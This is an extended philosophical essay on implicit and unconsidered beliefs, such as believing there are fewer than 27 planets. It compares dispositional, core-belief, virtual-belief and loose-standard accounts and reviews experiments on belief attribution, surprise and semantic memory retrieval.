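Beliefs like the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena are a more serious problem for the dispositional account of implicit belief. Moore and Botterill think that the only typical disposition here is to say that he died there if one wants to be informative, which they call "lamentably thin". They leave out some dispositions that depend little on desires. Someone with this belief would be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the room where Napoleon died, and she would infer from her belief that he died on an island. But the fewer typical dispositions a belief has, the less distinguishes having it from being ready to form it, and the belief that there are fewer than 27 planets has very few. Apart from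 being ready to agree with it, the woman is mainly disposed to be surprised by a claim or chart that gives too many planets. Such a claim or chart also raises the question of how many there are, so whether her surprise would show an earlier belief is open to dispute. Dispositionalists have a stronger case with the man with the letter, because he relies on his chair when nothing has raised any question about it.

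## The view that such attributions are true only in a loose sense

The woman in the planets case has no stored record that there are fewer than 27 planets, and believing it would incline her to do very little. Yet it sounds fine to say that she believes it. Perhaps people use "believes" loosely. A man who checks his refrigerator before shopping and says "it's empty" has not made a mistake if there is a jar of mustard at the back. Similarly, it may be acceptable to say that the woman believes there are fewer than 27 planets, although she is in no state with that content.

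### Virtual belief

Mark Crimmins made a proposal of this kind in "Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs" (1992). Roughly, a person virtually believes p if she is, in the relevant respects, as if she had an explicit belief that p. (Frankish (1998) uses the same term for something else, namely beliefs that people form actively by adopting a policy of using a proposition as a premise.)

One way to apply the definition is to imagine a twin who differs from the woman only in having also stored that there are fewer than 27 planets. The twins would give the planetarium guide the same answers, and a chart with 30 planets would surprise them both, so the woman virtually believes that there are fewer than 27. By contrast, someone who has never worked out 17 × 24 does not virtually believe that it equals 408, because only a twin who had stored the answer would notice the mistake in the tile invoice.

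The words "in the relevant respects" are necessary because the twins are never exactly alike. The twin with the extra record might answer slightly faster, and she could forget that there are eight planets and still have her answer. If differences like these always counted, hardly anyone would virtually believe anything, so a defender of the proposal has to say which differences matter and why.

Virtual belief resembles belief as dispositionalists understand it, but here explicit belief is more basic, since the woman qualifies only by resembling someone with a stored record. The comparison with a twin avoids Moore and Botterill's objection that the same belief inclines different people to do different things, because the twin has the same desires and other beliefs. Unlike the core-belief view, the proposal does not require that p follow from anything the person has stored. For example, habit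 alone could make a man act as if he had stored that the chair will hold him.

*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* counts Crimmins among the representationalists who noticed that people seem to have far more beliefs than records. It also lists Pat Manfredi, who published "Tacit Beliefs and Other Doxastic Attitudes" in 1993. If there are doxastic (belief-related) attitudes other than belief, the woman might have one of them towards the proposition about 27 planets, and people might call it belief because they have no better word.

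### What the everyday sentence means

Even if the woman virtually believes that there are fewer than 27 planets, that does not settle what people mean when they say that she believes it. They might be saying something literally true by a relaxed standard, something false but useful, or something true about a pattern in her behaviour that involves no separate item in her mind.

Suppose the standard depends on the context. The guide at the planetarium is deciding what to explain, so he cares whether it would be news to the woman that there are fewer than 27 planets. By that standard, she already believes it. A psychologist planning a memory experiment might care only about what she has stored, and by that standard she does not believe it. Similarly, the man with the mustard would not call his refrigerator empty if he were about to tip it on its side.

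Drayson describes proposals by Egan, and by Elga and Rayo, that treat a person's beliefs or information as relative to contexts and purposes. Such proposals can help make sense of people who seem to have conflicting beliefs. Someone seeing an optical illusion might believe, for the purpose of guiding her vision, that light is coming from above, while believing for more general purposes that it is coming from below. The proposals also suit cases where people can use information for one task but not for another. Most people would quickly agree that "bookkeeper" has three double letters in a row, but many could not think of such a word if asked for one.

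In these examples, the purpose is the believer's. If the standard depends instead on the speaker's purpose, the guide and the psychologist can both speak truly about the same woman at the same moment. The psychologist would still sound odd saying, "You're right that she believes it, but she doesn't." The psychologist would have to explain that she meant something different by "believes", just as the man would have to explain what he meant if someone pointed out the mustard.

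A stricter philosopher could say that the refrigerator is not empty and that the woman does not believe there are fewer than 27 planets, even if it is convenient to say otherwise. Hard instrumentalists go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that beliefs exist in any sense but accept that attributing them is useful. Fictionalists also deny or play down the existence of beliefs, but they liken attributing beliefs to telling a story, while instrumentalists liken it to devising a scientific instrument or model that predicts well. A representationalist could adopt either idea for implicit beliefs alone, and say that the woman really believes there are eight planets but that her belief that there are fewer than 27 is a useful fiction.

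This selective position has to explain why some false attributions are useful and others are not. Supposing that the woman believes there are fewer than 27 planets helps the guide, but supposing that she believes there are fewer than five would not. The obvious explanation is that she is like someone who believes there are fewer than 27. But then the guide has conveyed something true about her, and it is hard to see why that isn't what he meant. Also, "she believes that there are eight planets and that there are fewer than 27" doesn't sound odd in the way that "she caught a cold and the last bus" does. This is some evidence that "believes" does not switch from a serious use to a pretend one halfway through the sentence.

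Soft instrumentalists avoid this difficulty by allowing that beliefs are real, though less robustly so than people ordinarily think. The encyclopedia compares beliefs to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but to say that a country is on the equator is to say something true about its position. Attributing a belief to someone likewise says something true about how she acts and responds, even if no representation in her mind corresponds to it. As the encyclopedia notes, this view fits well with dispositionalism, and on implicit beliefs, soft instrumentalists and dispositionalists seem to disagree only about how real beliefs are.

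A representationalist can be a soft instrumentalist about implicit beliefs only. On this combined view, the explicit belief that there are eight planets is like a national border with a fence along it, and the implicit belief that there are fewer than 27 is like the equator, which has no fence. Both appear as lines on a map, and travellers can truly say that they have crossed either.

There may also be no fact about which patterns are beliefs. Dennett and Donald Davidson both held that two incompatible interpretations of a person can be equally good, and that it may then be indeterminate what she believes. One interpreter might say the woman has a belief about 27 planets, while another says she has only the belief that there are eight and an ability to compare numbers. Both would make the same predictions about her.

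### How people use the word

Some experiments bear on the context-dependent account's claim about ordinary speakers. Most were originally designed to test whether people think that knowing something requires believing it. In a study by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, people read about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam. On the last question, she panics and cannot recall when Queen Elizabeth died. She writes down 1603, which is correct, but she thinks she is guessing. Of those asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, but only 37% of a separate group said that she believed it.

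Rose and Schaffer replied that people had taken the question to be about what Kate was consciously thinking. They asked instead whether she still believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind", or whether she was disposed to believe it. With these wordings, about 60% attributed both knowledge and belief to her. The second wording is less suitable than it looks, because Audi distinguishes being disposed to believe something from believing it.

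*Belief through thick and thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2013) proposes that people have two notions of belief. Someone who merely takes p to be true, or stores it as information, has a thin belief. A thick belief involves something more, such as liking that p is true, openly endorsing it or acting to promote it. One of the paper's examples is a politician who can explain exactly why it is good to help the poor, but does nothing for an aid bill when supporting it would have almost no downside for him. He seems to believe in the thin sense, but not the thick one, that the bill is important.

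They tested this with two stories from earlier research by Murray, Sytsma and Livengood. Karen, a physics student, answers in an exam that the earth revolves around the sun, but still accepts her parents' teaching that it does not. Cassie, a border collie, barks four times when someone asks her what 2 + 2 is. For each story, the researchers recruited more than 300 people online in the United States and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group read the original story and answered whether the character believed the proposition. The second answered the same question about a version in which the character also endorsed the proposition to others, Karen by explaining her answer to friends and Cassie by barking the answers to help other dogs. The third read the original story but answered whether the character thought, "at least on some level", that the proposition was true.

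| | Original story, "believe" | Added endorsement, "believe" | Original story, "at least on some level … think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen: the earth revolves around the sun | 11% | 61% | 66% |
| Cassie: 2 + 2 = 4 | 48% | 66% | 70% |

*Percentage who attributed the belief*

The different wording also reduced the share of people who said Karen knew the proposition but denied that she believed or thought it, from 37% to 12%. In another experiment, 100 people answered both the "believe" and the "think" question about one of the original stories. Again, more of them agreed that the character thought it on some level than that she believed it (52% against 20% for Karen, and 68% against 46% for Cassie).

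These results show that people's willingness to attribute a belief depends heavily on the wording of the question, but it is less clear that they reveal two notions of belief. The new question replaced "believe" with "think" and also added "at least on some level", so we cannot tell from the experiments which change mattered more. The added phrase probably had a large effect of its own. In the main experiment, 47% of those who answered the "think" question about Karen also said that she knew the earth revolves around the sun. When Buckwalter and colleagues asked 64 other people whether she knew it "at least on some level", 80% said yes. Perhaps the phrase just makes people more willing to apply any mental verb.

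People are not always this willing to attribute belief. Buckwalter and colleagues also described Sloan, who has never attended his astronomy class and picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question at random. Only 28% of participants agreed that at least on some level he thought the answer was right, and 23% said that he believed it.

None of these characters resembles the woman in the planets case. Kate has reviewed the date many times, Karen's teachers have taught her the answer, and even Sloan has the right option in front of him. The experiments concern trouble with recall, conflicting opinions, animal minds and guesses. None of them involves a proposition that somebody has never considered but would accept at once. The definition of thin belief does not settle the woman's case either, because she has not stored that there are fewer than 27 planets but might still count as taking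 it to be true.

The experiments do weaken one argument for saying that she believed it. She would probably tell the guide "I knew that already", but people often attribute knowledge where they deny belief, so they might not agree that she already believed it. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood suggest that belief, unlike knowledge, requires conviction or mental assent. Augustine held that nobody believes anything without first thinking that it is to be believed, which would rule out unconsidered beliefs. Buckwalter and colleagues doubt that ordinary people share his view, but did not test a case like hers.

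The experiments also provide little direct evidence that standards shift with context, because Buckwalter and colleagues changed either what the character did or the wording of the question. A direct test would have to keep the woman's story and the word "believes" the same and vary only why someone is asking.

Other work suggests that people distinguish beliefs by their function. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that people use one concept of belief to keep track of what others take to be true, and another for beliefs that reveal more about a person's social identity. In experiments by Van Leeuwen (2025) and two co-authors, participants treated beliefs meant to be accurate differently from beliefs with other functions, such as social signalling. If so, "believes" is flexible in more than one way. But this distinction does not help with the woman's case, because the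 belief about 27 planets signals nothing about her loyalties.

### Is there still a disagreement?

If the standard for "believes" varies with context, the philosophers who disagree about the planets case may just be using different standards. They can all agree about what the woman has stored and that she would say yes at once. Someone who treated hers as one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases could say "she has never thought about it, but it wouldn't be news to her". It is hard to name a fact about the woman that the word "believes" would add to this description.

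There is also a good case that the dispute is substantive. Whether whales are fish might once have seemed a question about the word "fish", but biologists had a reason to classify whales as mammals, whatever common usage was, because whales have more in common with other mammals in their anatomy and ancestry. Representationalists similarly think that stored representations are the important kind of state because they explain what people do. Schwitzgebel denies that minds divide neatly into what they have stored and what they can derive. The two sides would still disagree about how memory works and what causes behaviour even if everyone stopped using the word "believes".

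The disagreement about the planets case is largely verbal, but the disagreement about what minds contain is not. Much of the trouble comes from expecting one answer to cover both everyday beliefs and the states that theorists posit, which Curry (2018) keeps apart in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*. The question about mental states still matters because everyone can agree that "he believes the chair will hold him" is a good thing to say about the man with the letter, and still disagree about what he has stored.

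### The four cases by a loose standard

Saying that the woman believes there are fewer than 27 planets is acceptable, because having a separate mental record of that fact would change almost nothing about her. The statement is false by the psychologist's standard, but few conversations require that standard.

By any usual standard, someone who has to work out 17 × 24 does not believe it equals 408. A teacher deciding whether to hand out calculators might say her pupils "know what 17 × 24 is", meaning they can work it out, but she would hardly say they believe it is 408.

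The man with the letter counts as virtually believing that the chair will hold him when we are explaining why he sat down so casually. But if he has only a habit, he can't use it to work out who else the chair would hold, as a twin with a stored belief could. So if his brother wants advice about where to sit, it may be misleading to say that the man believes the chair is strong enough.

The person facing the shelf would not react as if she had stored the information that there are more than three red books on it. If someone had secretly removed the red books, a twin who had stored this would be surprised on looking up, but she would not. Someone who thinks she doesn't need to be told about the books might say "she can see that for herself", but this credits her with good eyesight and a clear view of the shelf, not with a belief about them.

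## Whether an unconsidered belief explains anything before the question is asked

On all four views, the woman in the planets case will say yes when someone asks whether there are fewer than 27 planets. The views differ most about what was true of her before the question. She must already have had the belief if it helped to explain something she did or thought during that time, but if it could explain nothing, there seems to be little reason to insist that she had it.

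### The idleness argument

Frise notes that we suppose people have many beliefs because this is part of the best explanation of what they do and experience. This suggests an argument against implicit beliefs:

1. A belief must be able to help explain what a person does or infers.
2. Until someone raises the question, the woman's explicit beliefs, together with her ability to reason from them, explain everything she does and infers about the number of planets.
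3. So a further belief that there are fewer than 27 would have nothing to explain.
4. Therefore, we have no reason to say that she has it.

The words "able to" matter because Price's belief about the land bridge had never affected what he did, but might have if he had wondered how wolves reached England. The belief about 27 planets could never make a difference, because whenever it might affect what the woman does, her belief that there are eight would have the same effect without it. So the argument relies on a claim about what beliefs are for, not just on a preference for attributing fewer of them.

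Some philosophers would question that claim. Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, argues that there are counterexamples to the common view that anyone who believes p must be disposed to treat p as true in reasoning. This is not enough to defeat the argument, because a belief that played no part in reasoning might still explain an action or a feeling. Dennett, as Chandler describes him, denies that beliefs have to be inner states that help cause behaviour. But he still uses beliefs to explain behaviour, so he too can ask whether the woman's explicit beliefs give the best explanation.

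The argument also assumes that we can tell which beliefs played a causal role. In *Radical Ascent*, a reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich discusses whether we can determine which of the propositions a network encodes are causally active on a given occasion. Suppose a neural network has learned to answer questions about the solar system, and all its information is spread across the same connections. There may then be no more reason to attribute one of its answers to "there are eight planets" than to "there are fewer than 27". If human memory is like this, we have no more reason to treat the woman's explicit belief as a cause than to treat her implicit one as a cause. But this casts doubt on the causal role of explicit beliefs more than it supports a causal role for implicit ones.

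### Sitting down and crossing the road

Nobody asks the man with the letter about his chair, so his sitting needs an explanation that doesn't depend on a question. If his mind inferred, without his noticing, that this chair would hold him, then it produced a representation with that content, and the belief is explicit. In a similar example, Frise realises that he needs food for a party and pictures a certain shop, and the image activates his unconscious belief that the shop sells food. If the man instead acted directly on a stored belief that chairs hold people, that belief explains his sitting, and if he acted from habit, the habit does. An implicit belief about this chair is not a further cause in any of these cases.

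D. H. Mellor's article "Conscious Belief" (1978) gives another example of a belief that a person may hold without noticing it, a belief about which side of the road traffic keeps to. Suppose a woman who has always lived in England looks right before stepping off the kerb, since the nearest cars come from that side. On a trip to Paris she may look right again and step in front of a car, although she knows that the French drive on the right. Looking right is therefore weak evidence of a belief, because habit alone can produce it. But at home she also waits for buses on the correct side, tells American visitors which way to look, and notices when a photograph of a London street is reversed. Unlike a habit of turning her head, a belief could explain all this. However, she probably learned explicitly as a child which side traffic keeps to, so the example is better evidence that unnoticed beliefs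 explain actions than that unstored beliefs do.

In a later paper, Mellor (1984) allows more readily for beliefs without a stored sentence. A person who wants water opens the tap because she believes that water flows only through open taps, whether or not the belief is conscious. The belief disposes her to go from representing water flowing to representing an open tap, and on Mellor's account this disposition represents the generalisation. The belief can then explain her action even if nothing in her memory states it. Cummins would presumably object that she is only carrying out an instruction, unless she can also use the generalisation as a premise, for example to conclude that a film showing water running from a closed tap is a trick.

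### Whether a more general belief explains more

A good causal explanation should include what made a difference to the effect and nothing else. Philosophers call this requirement proportionality. Suppose a 13-amp fuse blows because a fault sends 40 amps through it. The fuse would also have blown at 35 or 50 amps, so "the current was far above 13 amps" is a better explanation than the exact figure.

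Suppose the man with the letter remembers that his uncle, who weighs 110 kg, sat in the chair at Christmas. He would still have sat down if he had instead remembered a heavy aunt sitting in it, or had known only that it was solid oak, as long as he took it to be strong enough for a person. So "He believed it would hold a person" may explain his sitting better than any more specific belief he has stored. Similarly, in Mellor's tap example, the general belief explains why someone opens a hotel tap she has never seen, which records about her taps at home do not.

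The same reply can be made in the planets case. Someone who still believes there are nine planets, as children were taught before astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, would react the same way to the 27 models in the toy shop. The woman's reaction depended on her taking there to be fewer than 27 planets, and her belief that there are exactly eight made no difference to it.

This is a good reply to the claim that her explicit beliefs explain everything, and it does not require a second record in her memory. The fact that the current was far above 13 amps does not compete with the fact that it was 40 amps. The reply helps core-belief theorists and dispositionalists, but not someone who thinks that every belief is a separate cause.

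However, proportionality alone cannot settle what a person believes. A ten-year-old who has never heard of cubes would react to the models as the woman does. Since 27 is the cube of 3, "she believes that the number of planets is less than the cube of 3" fits the child's reaction equally well, but the child does not believe this in any ordinary sense. The reply therefore needs a further condition, such as that the person can understand p. It also leaves open when the woman acquired the belief, because seeing the box of models may have prompted her to consider the question.

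### Believing it will hold and not believing it will break

Perhaps the man sits down simply because he does not believe that the chair will break. He also has no thought that the paint is wet, that the cat is asleep on the seat, or that someone has sawn through a leg. An advantage of this explanation is that he does not need thousands of beliefs ruling out everything that could go wrong.

A bet would not easily tell the two explanations apart. Someone could offer the man £5 if the chair holds him, on condition that he pays £50 if it breaks. If he believes it will hold, he should accept, and if he has no view, he should want to look at it first. But the offer itself raises the question of whether the chair will hold, and it gives him evidence that it may not, since people seldom propose such bets about sound chairs.

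Warnings are not much use either. A man who believes the chair is sound and a man with no view about it will both let a guest sit down without a word. They are more likely to differ if the guest says she is afraid of breaking it, but her remark is again a prompt. The believer will tell her not to worry, while the man with no view should check. Similarly, in Ryle's thin-ice passage, which *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes, the believer also objects when others deny that the ice is thin.

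Plans are a better test, because people can make them without anyone mentioning the risk. Suppose the man is taking his elderly mother to an outdoor concert and has two folding chairs, one sturdy and one light. He packs the sturdy one, although it is heavier. Not believing that the sturdy chair will break can't explain this choice, because he doesn't believe that the light one will break either. The lack of a belief can leave a person with no reason against an option, but it can't give him a reason to prefer that option to another. Sitting in the nearest chair requires no such reason, so it is weak evidence of belief.

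The traffic example does better on this test than the chair example. A pedestrian who merely lacked beliefs about where cars would come from would have no reason to look right first. Something must explain why pedestrians do look right first, though it could be a habit rather than a belief.

John Searle's notion of the Background offers another explanation. According to Ratcliffe's *Realism, Biologism and 'The Background'*, Searle holds that intentional states, or states about something, can function only with the help of capacities that are not about anything. Searle even counts our taking there to be a real world as part of the Background. On this view, the man would have no belief about the chair's strength, only an ability to deal with chairs. That ability explains why he sits down so smoothly, which a mere lack of belief does not. But it does not explain why he packs the sturdy chair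 for his mother, because he has to compare the two chairs to make that choice.

### What surprise shows

If the chair collapsed, the man would be astonished, which may seem to show that he had expected it to hold. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) defends a theory that fits this reasoning. On this theory, people have "schemas", organised bodies of belief about objects, events and situations. An unconscious mechanism continuously compares the currently active schemas with incoming information, and a large enough conflict causes the feeling of surprise.

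The reviewed experiments show that people can be surprised when they have not consciously predicted anything. In the most common design, participants complete a series of similar trials and usually learn the pattern without being told to. The experimenters then change something, such as the colour of a shape or the sex of a recorded speaker. Most participants report surprise, but report none if the earlier trials already included the change. In another study, participants opened the laboratory door to leave and found a strange room outside.

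Few of the participants can have asked themselves beforehand whether the way out would still be there. But they had come in through the building, so they probably had a stored schema of it, and the strange room conflicted with that schema. Reisenzein and colleagues call the beliefs involved "implicit", but a belief that belongs to a stored schema is not necessarily implicit in the sense of having no record. The surprise shows that the participants were already in some state that conflicted with what they saw, but not that this state had the content "there is no strange room behind this door".

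Some psychologists doubt that surprise requires any earlier expectation. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've got some explaining to do*, avoid the phrase "unexpected event" because it suggests that a person had expectations about the event, which is not always so. They argue that an outcome is more surprising if it is harder to explain. On this account, the man might be astonished because he can't see why a sound-looking chair gave way, even if he had expected nothing. Reisenzein and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether difficulty of explanation affects surprise.

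The strength of a person's surprise does not show whether they already had the belief either. Price, in *The Dispositional Analysis*, imagines being sure that heavy rain in the Lake District will last all day, and knowing that the brook will then probably be impassable by evening. He would be astonished if the rain stopped at lunchtime, but only somewhat surprised if he could still cross the brook. He may already have had a weaker belief about the brook, or he may have worked out how likely it was to be passable only when he saw it. Both explanations predict the same degree of surprise. Reisenzein and colleagues report that in a quiz study, people's surprise at the solutions closely matched how unexpected the solutions were, with an average correlation of 0.78. But the participants had already rated how certain they were of their answers, so the study did not involve unconsidered propositions.

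The timing of a schema's activation is more informative. *Artificial Surprise* (Macedo et al., 2009) describes an earlier version of the same model, in which the mechanism also uses only schemas that are currently active. A chart of 30 planets can conflict with the woman's knowledge of the solar system only after bringing that knowledge to mind, so her surprise fits the view that she noticed a conflict at the time. The man is already relying on his chair when it collapses, so a schema about sitting is plausibly active beforehand. His surprise is therefore better evidence of an earlier state, though that state might still be about chairs in general.

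### Knowledge and justification

Whether the woman already believed that there were fewer than 27 planets affects whether she already knew it. It also bears on what epistemologists call the problem of stored beliefs. Many stored beliefs seem justified even when the person who holds them isn't thinking of them, but as McCain points out, it is unclear what evidence they rest on.

Stored beliefs are a particular difficulty for internalists, who think that only a person's mental life determines what she is justified in believing. Goldman's Ichabod, for instance, has forgotten all his evidence for a belief he still holds. Internalists cannot say, as externalists can, that memory preserves the justification he once had, because his past would then affect his justification without affecting his present mind. *Evidentialism and the problem of stored beliefs* discusses Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's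 proposal that the evidence a person is disposed to retrieve justifies her stored beliefs. Frise adds that even Ichabod presumably has some reason to believe the proposition whenever he thinks of it, such as a feeling that it is familiar.

Unlike Ichabod, who has a belief but has lost his evidence for it, the woman had excellent evidence and perhaps no belief. Epistemologists distinguish having good reason to believe something from having a justified belief in it. All sides can agree that she had good reason to believe that there were fewer than 27 planets, since she knew that there were eight. But if she had no belief about it, she had no justified belief, and if knowledge requires belief, she did not know it either, though she may have been in a position to.

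Frise offers a possible compromise. For representationalists who accept his argument that there are no stored beliefs in the strict sense, he defines a derivative sense, which he calls "D-belief". A person D-believes a proposition if and only if she meets three conditions:

1. she is ready to believe it;
2. she is also ready to think that she believed it before;
3. she has no tendency to think that she has doubted or rejected it since.

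A person D-knows that p if she D-believes it, p is true, and she is disposed to know it. Frise designed these definitions for cases like the phone in the pocket, and he holds that people are at most disposed to believe things that would strike them as new. But the woman seems to satisfy the definitions too. She would agree at once that there are fewer than 27 planets, and would sincerely tell the guide that she had known it already. So in a sense she did know. Someone who has to work out 17 × 24 does not D-believe the answer, because she would not think she had believed it before.

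The definitions also give a plausible result about the red books. Frise discusses Goldman's example of a train passenger who has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. The passenger could acquire justified beliefs about the landscape just by looking, but he does not have them yet. He does not D-believe anything about its details because he would not think he had believed it earlier. According to Frise, dispositionalists reach the same verdict by excluding dispositions that involve getting new information through the senses. This exclusion does not help with 17 × 24, since working out the answer requires no new sensory information.

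D-belief is still a poor guide to whether someone had a belief before being asked, because it depends partly on what she would think about her own past, and people can be wrong about that. If she makes an inference quickly enough, the conclusion may feel familiar even though she has only just reached it.

### Blame for consequences that nobody drew

Suppose a host knows that his guest is allergic to peanuts and that satay sauce contains them. He never connects the two facts, and he serves her chicken satay. The conclusion that the dish will harm her is only a step or two from his stored beliefs, so a simple core-belief view implies that he believed it. He would then have served her food that he believed would harm her. This seems too harsh, because most people would call him careless but not malicious.

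The other views fit this judgment better. Audi could say the host was only disposed to believe the dish was dangerous. A dispositionalist would point out that he was not disposed to warn his guest or cook something else. Core-belief theorists can reply that the two facts were in different fragments of his memory, but then they need more than a short derivation to explain why the woman believes there are fewer than 27 planets.

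We can blame the host without settling what he believed. It is enough that the danger was serious and that he could easily have put the facts together. We would blame him less if he could have inferred the danger only from a long chain of facts about an obscure additive. His belief matters more to the kind of blame he deserves, because it is worse to harm someone knowingly than through carelessness.

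### Evidence that would favour each view

Evidence about what people do when nobody has asked them could settle some of the disagreement. Heal (1994) discusses what would show that a person who cannot state a theory has a separate inner element for each of its propositions. The evidence would be patterns among her explicit beliefs, such as what happens to the others when she gives one up. A similar test could apply to the chair. Suppose the man learns that chairs of that make often break. If he at once stops sitting in his, stops offering it to guests and leaves it behind when he packs for his mother, a single state probably explained all three behaviors. If he stops offering it to guests but still sits down in it with a letter, his own sitting was probably a habit.

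The core-belief view would gain support if such changes regularly followed from changes in what people had stored, and extended to the obvious consequences without a prompt. Audi's view would gain support if merely asking a question made a lasting difference. For example, people who had answered the question about 27 planets might later spot mistakes in charts that other people missed, although both groups knew there were eight. Experiments on response times and memory bear on how much people work out only when asked.

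Dispositionalism would be better supported if asking the question changed almost nothing, and if people with quite different records made the same plans and felt the same surprise. Findings about the woman's memory or behaviour could do little to support the view that the attribution is only loosely true. Its defenders would need to show that people who agree about everything she has stored and everything she would do still give different answers about whether she "already believed" it when they have different reasons for asking.

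## Human evidence on what is stored and what is worked out when asked

Nobody can search the woman's memory for a record that there are fewer than 27 planets, but psychologists can measure how long people take to answer questions and what mistakes they make. If a person retrieves an answer, her speed should depend mainly on how well she learned it and how recently she used it. If she derives it, she should take longer the more inference it requires. In the simplest case, the time is a + bn, where n is the number of inferential steps, b is the time per step, and a is the time for everything else, such as reading the question and pressing a button.

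Her mistakes should differ too. Suppose she can still recall nine out of ten facts she learned last week, and that forgetting one doesn't affect the others. If she stored a conclusion as one of those facts, she has a 90% chance of still knowing it. If she has to derive it from two of them, the chance is 81%, or 59% if she needs five.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this logic against Schwitzgebel, who asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. They treat this as an empirical question. Someone who has stored only that there are eight should take longer to judge that there are fewer than 127. Schwitzgebel also asks about −i²e⁰√64 planets, which equals eight. Someone who has never heard of imaginary numbers could not judge whether there are that many planets until she learned what the symbols mean.

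They admit that a fast answer is not always retrieved from memory. Remembering an old password can take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush, although few people have stored that comparison. A fair test therefore has to compare answers that need different amounts of inference but are equally familiar, which has proved difficult.

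### Whether a canary has skin

The best-known attempt is Allan Collins and Ross Quillian's "Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory" (1969). Quillian had written a computer program that arranged concepts in a hierarchy, with "canary" below "bird" and "bird" below "animal". To save space, it stored each property once, at the highest level where it applied. "Can sing" went with canaries, "can fly" with birds and "has skin" with animals. To determine whether a canary has skin, the program had to move up two levels.

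Collins and Quillian tested whether human memory works in the same way. Participants read sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. On average they took about 1.31 seconds to confirm sentences like "a canary can sing", 1.38 seconds for "a canary can fly" and 1.47 seconds for "a canary has skin". Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a guide for psychology students, reports that each extra level adds about 75 milliseconds.

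The extra time fits the core-belief view, since few people have ever thought about the skin of canaries and they may infer that canaries have it from a few more general facts. But the delay could also arise because people hear about canaries singing far more often than about their skin. "Cognitive Economy in Semantic Memory" (1972), by Carol Conrad, tested this second explanation. She asked people to describe things such as canaries, birds and animals, and counted how often they mentioned each property. These counts predicted how quickly other people confirmed the sentences, and once she allowed for them, the number of levels made little difference. The participants might therefore have had a direct but weak record that canaries have skin.

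The idea that people would avoid storing redundant facts came from computing. Langston, in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, points out that computers had little memory to spare and that it is unclear whether brains have the same problem. A brain may have room for a few thousand redundant facts about animals.

Other findings are hard to explain by counting levels. According to a University of Minnesota textbook, people confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", though robins and ostriches are about equally far below birds in the hierarchy. Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found in 1973 that people were faster to call some mammals animals than to call them mammals, although "mammal" is the nearer category. These results suggest that people sometimes compare features. To decide whether an Airedale is an animal, someone might check that Airedales breathe, move and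 reproduce, without using the fact that Airedales are dogs.

Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, tried to remove the effects of familiarity by teaching people new categories in four experiments. In the first, participants studied coloured shapes whose properties formed a hierarchy. For example, all the shapes of one colour might be large. They then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". In the second, participants learned nested categories of imaginary bugs, and in the third, a tree of new categories. The pattern that Collins and Quillian's model predicts appeared only in the fourth, in which participants learned the hierarchy as pairs of made-up category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store information in a hierarchy and infer answers from it, but that they find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

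The fourth experiment shows that answer times can reveal inference when researchers control what people have learned. This weakens Schwitzgebel's claim that no realistic experiment could distinguish a stored belief from an inferred one, although learning in a laboratory for an hour or so may differ from learning about animals over a lifetime. The other three experiments support Schwitzgebel by suggesting that researchers can't tell how people have stored something just from how it is logically organised.

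The core-belief view is compatible with differences in what people store. Murphy and colleagues remark that someone with long experience of killer whales might well have stored that they breathe air, but hardly anyone would store this about robins. On the core-belief view, the expert's belief about killer whales is explicit, while her belief about robins is implicit. But it is hard to maintain on this view that the number of steps in a logical derivation sets the limit of implicit belief if people reach many of their answers by comparing features instead.

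Audi sees a bigger difference between the two cases. On his view, the expert believes that killer whales breathe air, but if she has never considered whether robins do, she is only disposed to believe it. Dispositionalists have no reason to make this distinction. Nobody would say that a man believes canaries have skin less firmly than he believes they can sing just because he takes 160 milliseconds longer to say so. The delay matters just as little by the loose standard, since it would hardly affect whether the fact was news to him.

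### Judging what is plausible instead of looking it up

Lynne Reder's "Plausibility Judgments versus Fact Retrieval" (1982) shows that inferred answers are not always slower than remembered ones. They would be if people usually searched their memories for the exact statement first and reasoned only when they failed to find it. Participants read short stories, including one about the heir to a hamburger chain who gets his French fries for free. They then saw statements such as "The heir got his French fries from his family's hamburger chain", which is plausible but was not in the story. One group decided whether they had read each statement, and another decided whether it was plausible, given the story. Reder tested people immediately, after 20 minutes or after two days.

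At first, the people judging plausibility were slower than the people deciding what they had read, but two days later they were faster. The people deciding what they had read had slowed down, as one would expect if their memories of the sentences were fading, while the people judging plausibility had sped up. Reder proposed that soon after reading, people tried to retrieve the exact statement even when they only needed to say whether it was plausible, and that later they stopped doing this and relied on the gist.

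Related experiments study the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a fact about someone the more facts they have learned about that person, as if each new fact made the others harder to find. This implies that knowing more should make experts slower, but Anderson (1983) reports that the effect shrinks when people can judge whether a statement is consistent with what they learned rather than whether they learned it. Someone who knows thirty facts about a lawyer, all to do with sailing, can quickly agree that the lawyer owns a life jacket without checking each fact.

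A person who works out an answer may also have a stored record of it that she didn't use. Some of the plausible statements in Reder's experiment had appeared in the stories, and people who judged them from the gist may still have had the sentences in memory. So evidence that the woman compares 8 with 27 when someone asks whether there are fewer than 27 planets would not prove that she had no record of the answer, though it would remove one reason for supposing that she had one.

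The results pose a problem for Audi's distinction between retrieving a belief and forming one. Suppose a reader stored the heir's supply of free fries as a separate fact, but two days later agrees with it only because it fits the story. If she still has the record, she believed the fact all along, even though she produced her answer by the process Audi associates with a mere disposition to believe. He can reply that she only needs to be able to retrieve the fact, whether or not she does. To test whether she can, researchers would have to prevent her from relying on the gist of the story.

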